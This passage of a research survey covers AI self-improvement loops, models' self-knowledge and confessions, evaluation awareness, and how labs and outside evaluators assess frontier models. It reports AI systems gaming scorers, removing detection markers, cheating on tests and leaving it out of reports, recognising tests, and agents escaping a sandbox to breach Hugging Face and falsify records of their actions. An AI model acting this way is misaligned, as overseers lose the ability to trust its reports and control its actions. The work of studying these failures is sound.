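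He and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts about its solutions to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model produced wrong answers that passed its own checks, but they later recovered, and the share of puzzles it solved kept rising. The researchers class this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is right. But the model did the arithmetic itself, so self-verification worked in this case. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A version trained to follow them succeeded with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base version succeeded with only one.

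### Loops with an outside score

Other loops use scoring that the model doesn't control. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. A separate program, written by the user, runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra, without knowing how the system found it.

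The scoring program still has to measure the right thing. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner later tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems. They found it was good at exploiting weaknesses in scoring programs, such as rounding errors that made invalid constructions look valid, so they had to make the scoring stricter.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, is a coding agent that applies a similar method to its own code. It edits its tools and procedures but not the underlying language model. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The 2025 system uses a test score instead of a proof. Over 80 rounds, its score on repairing a set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. A repair counted as successful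 if it passed the software project's own tests.

In a separate trial, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such claims. The score was external in that it didn't depend on the model's opinion, but the agent could alter the evidence used to calculate it.

In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme used a loop of this kind for safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Publicly available safety benchmarks supplied the scores, and the agents also had to preserve most of the target model's general ability. The best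 methods reduced all ten kinds of failure. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents' results are the best of those they found. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents. The held-out tests make it less likely that the agents merely learned to pass particular benchmarks, but the study covers only failures that people already knew how to measure.

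*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research lack such a measure. For instance, there is no answer key for judging whether the available evidence shows that a new model is safe. The paper warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that both the agents and the people checking them miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Wilson and colleagues' results make this more worrying, because the errors that did not cancel out were the ones that shared a pattern.

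### Whether the ceiling moves with capability

Some models can train on their own judgement for much longer than others before they collapse. He et al. trained seven models this way, under settings chosen to speed up collapse, until fewer than 1% of the rewards were accurate. This took 14 to 22 steps for three models and 112 to 195 for the other four. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. A better starting model therefore seems to postpone collapse, although all seven reached it.

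A model's earlier training may matter more than its general capability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the only model that stayed stable under majority voting was a small one specialised in mathematics, and it did so only on mathematics problems. Even that model collapsed when it was rewarded for its own certainty. Several of these studies rely heavily on Qwen models, which earlier research found could improve even when rewards were unrelated to correctness. The results may therefore not apply to other model families.

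More training can also leave less room for self-improvement. Sun and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model at three stages of training. The earliest version had the largest gap between its ordinary and selected answers and improved fastest, while the fully trained version was close to its limit. Selecting added little to the fully trained version because its ordinary answers had become almost as good as its selected ones, which doesn't mean that its judgement had become worse.

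The researchers also tried raising the limit by adding answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. On the easier set, one gained 0.1 points and the other lost 0.8. By the end of self-training, both models were already within three points of DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the easier set, so its answers could add little there.

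There has been no comparable sign of a ceiling when the score comes from running a program. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A model can't raise this figure by becoming more confident, although the evaluator must also check that the faster program still does the same job. However, these results compare successive models that people built with new data and more computing power, so they don't show one system improving itself.

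For a loop to sustain itself, each improvement must lead to another at least as large. Suppose an improvement makes research 10% more productive, and each gain leads to another half its size. The later gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, so the total never exceeds 20%. If each gain led to another of equal size, there would be no such limit. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of the models it runs on 23% faster, but that calculation is a small part of training, so total training time fell by only 1%. To sustain the loop, that 1% reduction would have to lead to another of at least 1%, which seems unlikely without further ideas or computing power from outside the loop.

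## What models know and report about their own behaviour

A company might ask an AI agent before deployment whether it would ever delete files without permission, and after deployment whether it did. The replies are useful only if the model can predict its actions and notice its mistakes, and is willing to report them. Most experiments test either ability or willingness, and the evidence for capable models is more favourable on ability than on willingness.

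### Predicting success

Calibration is the simplest kind of self-knowledge to measure. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the options closely matched how often those options were right, and calibration improved with size. Larger models were also better at judging their own free-form answers, and the researchers took this as a sign that verification was improving faster than generation.

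Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On new kinds of task, the estimates still helped to identify questions the models could answer, but they were poorly calibrated. When the researchers compared two models of similar ability, each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so the estimates reflected more than the general difficulty of the questions.

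By 2026 the trend with size was less clear. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer scored 0.105, while five models did worse than guessing. Within each generation, the larger model had the better score.

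But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports complete certainty scores 0.1, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Larger models may therefore score better partly because they make fewer mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) separately tested whether models' estimates distinguished the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Most models did better than chance, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making the distinction, except among Claude models. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

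Models can be extremely overconfident about problems that nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated and had the model attempt the other 87. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). The proofs were checked in Lean, though a few assume some geometric facts. Selecting problems with high estimates favours those whose chances the model overestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller on problems that someone else chose.

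The estimates still helped to rank the problems. A solved problem had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than an unsolved one (an AUROC of 0.71), compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, the evidence is weak, because chance alone would put at least four of the nine solved problems in the top group about 7% of the time.

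Models may have better information about whether their answers are right than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations, the numbers passed between their layers, contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right. The confidence models state is almost unrelated to this signal. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence matched the signal greatly reduced calibration error.

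A model often needs outside information to notice its own mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job correctly. The agent received an error message when its code failed to run but usually received nothing when it broke a company policy, so a more honest agent in the same position would still have reported success.

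### Predicting conduct

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests it used information its behaviour doesn't reveal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that the model might be simulating its response to the situation. This objection matters little for certification, because an accurate simulation would be just as useful.

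Later work supports the idea of privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour. In every model family tested, they helped more than explanations written by outside models, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another. However, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence of privileged access when it compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

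Models can also describe tendencies they acquired in fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code or make high-risk decisions, and according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the models could then describe these tendencies without being trained to. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights. The models reported the weights accurately, which they could not have done from general knowledge about AI. This is some of the best evidence for self-knowledge, because such a report could reveal a tendency that the developer didn't know about. However, the researchers trained each tendency deliberately, which may make it easier to report than one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

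Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested conduct more broadly and found little self-knowledge. They measured how often nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations. These included giving in to a user's pushback, lying under pressure and breaking policies as an agent. They then correlated each model's measured rates with predictions from several sources, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

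| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
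| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. In some of the evaluations, nearly all of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so this wasn't because all models behave alike. The self-predictions did contain a little information that other models' behaviour lacked. Frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 more accurate than those of smaller models, but the margin of error (−0.12 to 0.17) doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

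Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that would reconcile these results with the favourable ones. A model's response to one prompt depends on a single computation, which the model may be able to reproduce or read. A rate across many situations doesn't appear in any single computation, so the model can't read it from one. Rates matter most for certification, because a developer can simply run a single prompt to see the response.

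Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour on similar questions, but also changed the behaviour. The retrained model's predictions therefore partly described its previous version, which is a problem for any system that is supposed to certify its successor.

### Detecting a change in activations

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to change something inside a model and ask it what changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activations that a word such as "dust" produces, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and identified the concept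 correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and injection strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. By the 3/n rule, this puts a model's rate of false reports below about 3%. An injection might make a model more likely to say yes, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

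These rates make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false positives. A positive report then proves that there was an injection, but a negative report only lowers the probability of one from 50% to about 44%.

The two most capable models tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best, but performance among the others didn't closely follow capability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that such tests underestimate models' abilities. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. Detection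 in a larger model, Qwen3-235B, was less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

A model may not need much insight into its own processing to detect an injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often guessed a common word such as "apple". Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

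In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed, and they did no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). The information was available, because a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) detected the changes with 75% to 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara reports it. A model that he fine-tuned for the task was almost perfect. These results don't conflict with those for Opus 4.1, because his models were much smaller.

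Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked how a model's ability to detect changes to its own activations developed during training. Their model, OLMo 3 32B, read nine sentences while they altered its activations on one of them, and then had to identify that sentence. Early in training the model answered at chance, 11.1%, while a probe was right 98.3% of the time. By the end of pretraining the model reached 89.6% and the probe 99.1%, so the model had learned to report most of what the probe could detect. Even on the untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, which is above chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the altered activations leave an obvious trace, and that finding it doesn't show a general ability to inspect one's own computation. Altering activations at a later layer also cut the trained model's accuracy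 to 37.7%.

One advantage of using probes for certification is that researchers can train them on changes they made themselves, so they know the right answers. A deception probe would need similar labels, which are much harder to obtain.

### Admitting a violation

A model that knows it broke a rule may still leave this out of its report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it followed each one. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers comparing this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward from its bad behaviour.

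In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke instructions. The share of violations it failed to confess would be about 9% if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. According to OpenAI, this is because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a false account that the judge will accept. The company calls this a key assumption and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. The assumption could fail for a more capable model, which might construct convincing lies more easily,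 although a better judge might also detect them more easily.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising that it had made a mistake. If so, these failures were mostly due to limited ability, and further training in honesty would not remove them.

Models often leave misconduct out of their reports when nobody asks them to disclose it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models 120 attempts each at coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because of a contradictory test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 83 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. Only 72 of the reports on these 264 attempts (27%) clearly explained the conflict to the user. A report that "all tests pass" could be true and still hide the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined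 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238.

The models behind the 27% figure were writing ordinary reports to a user, so the figure doesn't show that confession training fails. It does show that an ordinary report is a poor substitute for a requested confession. The large differences between current models also suggest that training affects honesty at least as much as capability does.

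Models also understate their misconduct when predicting it. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' predictions of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The researchers tried to find out whether models concealed the higher rate or did not know it, but could not fully rule out either explanation.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness weakens both self-reports and outside tests. A question about how a model would behave in deployment can look like a test to the model, so its answer may be as unrepresentative as its tested behaviour.

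The 3/n rule gives a rough estimate of how much the evidence from outside tests weakens when a model can recognise them. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but always behaves well in those it recognises, so only the others provide evidence. If it recognises none, the results show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 20%, the other 2,400 tests give a bound of about 1 in 800. If it recognises 99%, only 30 tests provide evidence and the bound is 1 in 10. This assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. If it mainly recognises tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, the remaining tests provide little evidence about whether it would do such harm.

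In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The same month, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported that awareness follows a power law in model size across four model families, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies the measure by the same factor. Researchers could therefore forecast the awareness of larger models.

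Later measurements do not support such a simple trend. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models from three families. Within a family, evaluation awareness sometimes rose and then fell with model size, or fell throughout. The layer where a probe best detected it also moved, from late in small models to early in large ones, so a study that probed every model at the same depth could find a false trend.

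By August 2026, there was little doubt that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The paper predicts that the problem will persist, and cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But the internal difference that the probe found doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in tests. The two sets of prompts may also differ in style, which a probe could detect without the model recognising that it is being tested.

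A model's statements probably understate its awareness of being evaluated, since Manek found that probes gave a consistently stronger signal than behaviour did. An evaluator who discards every test in which the model mentions being evaluated may therefore keep many that the model recognised as tests without saying so.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, is one of the better arguments that the limits of self-certification change with capability. If models recognise more tests as they improve, evaluators will learn less about their conduct from the same number of tests. This limits anyone's behavioural testing, and an outside evaluator can overcome it only with evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware, such as records of its behaviour in real use.

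### What a truthful report adds

An admission is valuable because it shows an investigator where to look. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, and then reported in its confession that the count was wrong. Anyone can confirm this by counting. A few such admissions among thousands of long answers could save a reviewer a lot of work, even if the model misses other violations.

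An agent's denial that it broke its instructions is harder to use than an admission. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 5% of sessions and never confesses to something it didn't do. If it admits 90% of its violations, about 0.5% of the sessions it reports as clean contain one. If it admits 27%, the figure is 3.7%. The agent's denial is the same in both cases, and asking again will not show which rate applies, for much the same reason that Wang's theorem gives for calibration.

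Measuring how often an agent admits its violations requires violations that have been confirmed independently, for example from server logs. With 20 known violations, an agent that admits 90% should admit about 18, and one that admits 27% should admit about five, so a small audit can tell them apart. Showing that an agent conceals or overlooks fewer than one violation in a thousand requires about 3,000 known violations, and the agent must admit all of them. In either audit, the known violations must resemble the ones that matter in real use, and the audit must be repeated if retraining changes how the agent behaves or what it admits.

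## What laboratories' self-assessments and outside evaluations have found

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes its own judgement that the model is safe enough. Employees make that judgement, so the model isn't strictly certifying itself, but they have a stake in the result and the model now does part of the assessment.

### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, explains how the company decided to release it. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's scaling policy made the final decision. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, ran some of the tests.

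Anthropic also discloses that it used Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure it, but does not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one.

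The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have passed through infrastructure that the model debugged. A model can also spoil a test without having hidden goals. Suppose a grading script crashes on very long answers, and the model repairs it by making the script skip them. If most failures occur in long answers, the measured failure rate falls. A person who read the change would probably notice, but Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand. Repeating a sample of the tests on infrastructure that the model never touched would help reveal such errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

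In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far its models have automated its own research, and had its own models do the rating. An index like this can rise because the models do more of the research, or because newer models rate the same work more generously. Having the newest model rate the older work again would help separate these explanations, but checking whether the ratings are right would still require ratings from people who know the work.

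### When tests no longer rule out a danger

One of Anthropic's safety thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below set levels on shorter tasks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future supporting software. Some thought it might already be close with sufficiently powerful software, and in one of Anthropic's tests, experimental software more than doubled the model's performance.

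If the 16 were a random sample of staff, up to about 17% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence, despite the unanimous answer. A larger survey would reduce that figure but still measure opinion, and colleagues who work with the same tools may share the same mistake.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's wider argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, so ruling out full automation leaves part of the danger unexamined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, kept these criticisms and noted that the argument did not cover Claude Mythos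 Preview, a more capable model.

METR objected to the quality of Anthropic's argument. Its review doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, and Opus 4.6 may well have been unable to replace a researcher. Anthropic had also acknowledged its uncertainty. It committed to preparing a report on sabotage risks, which its policy requires only for models that cross the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about capability.

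The same problem occurred in cybersecurity, where Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in one set of tests when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic says its existing benchmarks can no longer track progress in that field. It also expects that current methods may soon make it difficult or impossible to rule out that a model has reached the next threshold for biological and chemical weapons. These cases support the claim that, with a fixed set of tests, developers can certify less about a model as it becomes more capable. Harder tests, which Anthropic is working on, could restore some of the lost coverage.

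In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of "very low" alignment risk for Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. By the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

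The Fable 5.1 card also describes METR's outside testing as "consistent with" an assessment by Anthropic, but doesn't cite the testing as a reason for the new alignment rating. Consistency may be weak support. Suppose test results are consistent with the developer's assessment 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A consistent result then multiplies the odds that the assessment is right by only about 1.2. An outside test adds much more support if it would probably have given a different result had the developer been wrong.

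### One model and three time horizons

METR is best known for estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

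| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longer tasks, so the upper limit becomes 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

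Anthropic's corrections to its own results for Opus 4.6 illustrate the second of these errors. With better cheating detection, Anthropic flagged 11 answers from a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, a tiny change compared with the effect of cheating on METR's estimate.

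METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

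Long time horizons are hard to measure even when a model doesn't cheat. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. The result doesn't show whether the model can manage two days' work or a month's. New tasks can raise the limit, but timing one person on a 160-hour task takes four working weeks.

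METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misconduct, and OpenAI had shared these incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether they have, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

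On 26 June, the day METR published this assessment, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator access to an internal software service. A much larger breach followed in July. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model that METR had not evaluated, so these incidents don't show that METR was wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol. But an outside evaluator can easily be reassured by the incidents a developer has noticed, when the more serious ones are those the developer has missed or misunderstood.

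### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

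OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and the tests resumed two days later, after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. More alerts might not have helped, because staff had investigated some of the warnings they received without recognising how serious they were.

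Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about different activity on its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. The companies identified the source of the attack from their combined records, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's.

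OpenAI and the outside investigators each reported things about the incident that the other could not easily have provided. OpenAI, which had the training history, found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, but they studied the agents' conduct during the attack in detail. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

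The accounts also emphasize different motives. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions online a primary motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many already had a way to produce the required answer but believed the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so these agents could have earned full marks without attacking anyone. OpenAI also describes this mistaken belief, so the accounts are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. Protecting the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to learn about the scorer.

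The test itself was also faulty. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If that holds across all 898 tasks, roughly 270 to 360 had no legitimate solution, and OpenAI's models may have already received credit for 70 or more of them. This is plausible because the scorer accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it. It would mean that the test had been overstating the models' abilities before the incident.

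#### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, none of which covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI claims that its production set-up can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, and that its review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The outside investigation did not check either claim.

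The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test whether these were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages, but comparing them is still a stronger check than accepting its assurance that nothing is missing.

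They could not read all of this material themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

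This model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked for a second analysis, the model suggested the first might have been too harsh. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out.

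The investigators were therefore from outside the developer, but much of their evidence passed through a model that the developer had built and that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues think human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. A model from another developer would have made the analysis more independent, although it might have made similar mistakes.

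### Faults in outside tests

Well-regarded tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI assembled after human engineers confirmed they were solvable. Developers have used it widely to compare models, and Anthropic reported a score of 80.8% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's later audits found faulty tests in both this benchmark and SWE-bench Pro.

Such faults can matter more as models improve. If 10% of the problems have tests that reject every reasonable solution, a model that could solve everything would lose ten points, while one that could solve 30% of the problems would lose only about three. A model near the top of the scale might gain most by guessing or memorising what the faulty tests expect, so the benchmark could rank a less capable model first.

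AI agents also took unsanctioned actions during test runs by AISI, an outside evaluator, in July and August 2026. Wijk and colleagues link to AISI's incident report on cyber testing. They also note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI's models or test environment. Several other incidents in 2026 arose in tests that outside evaluators had misconfigured. Spreading dangerous tests across more organisations gives more people a chance to notice a problem, but it also creates more environments from which an agent might escape.

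### What so few cases can establish

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible, such as a developer seeing warnings and misjudging them, but not how often it happens. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". We know that Opus 4.6 helped to debug its own tests because Anthropic disclosed it, and a company that did the same without disclosing it would look better.

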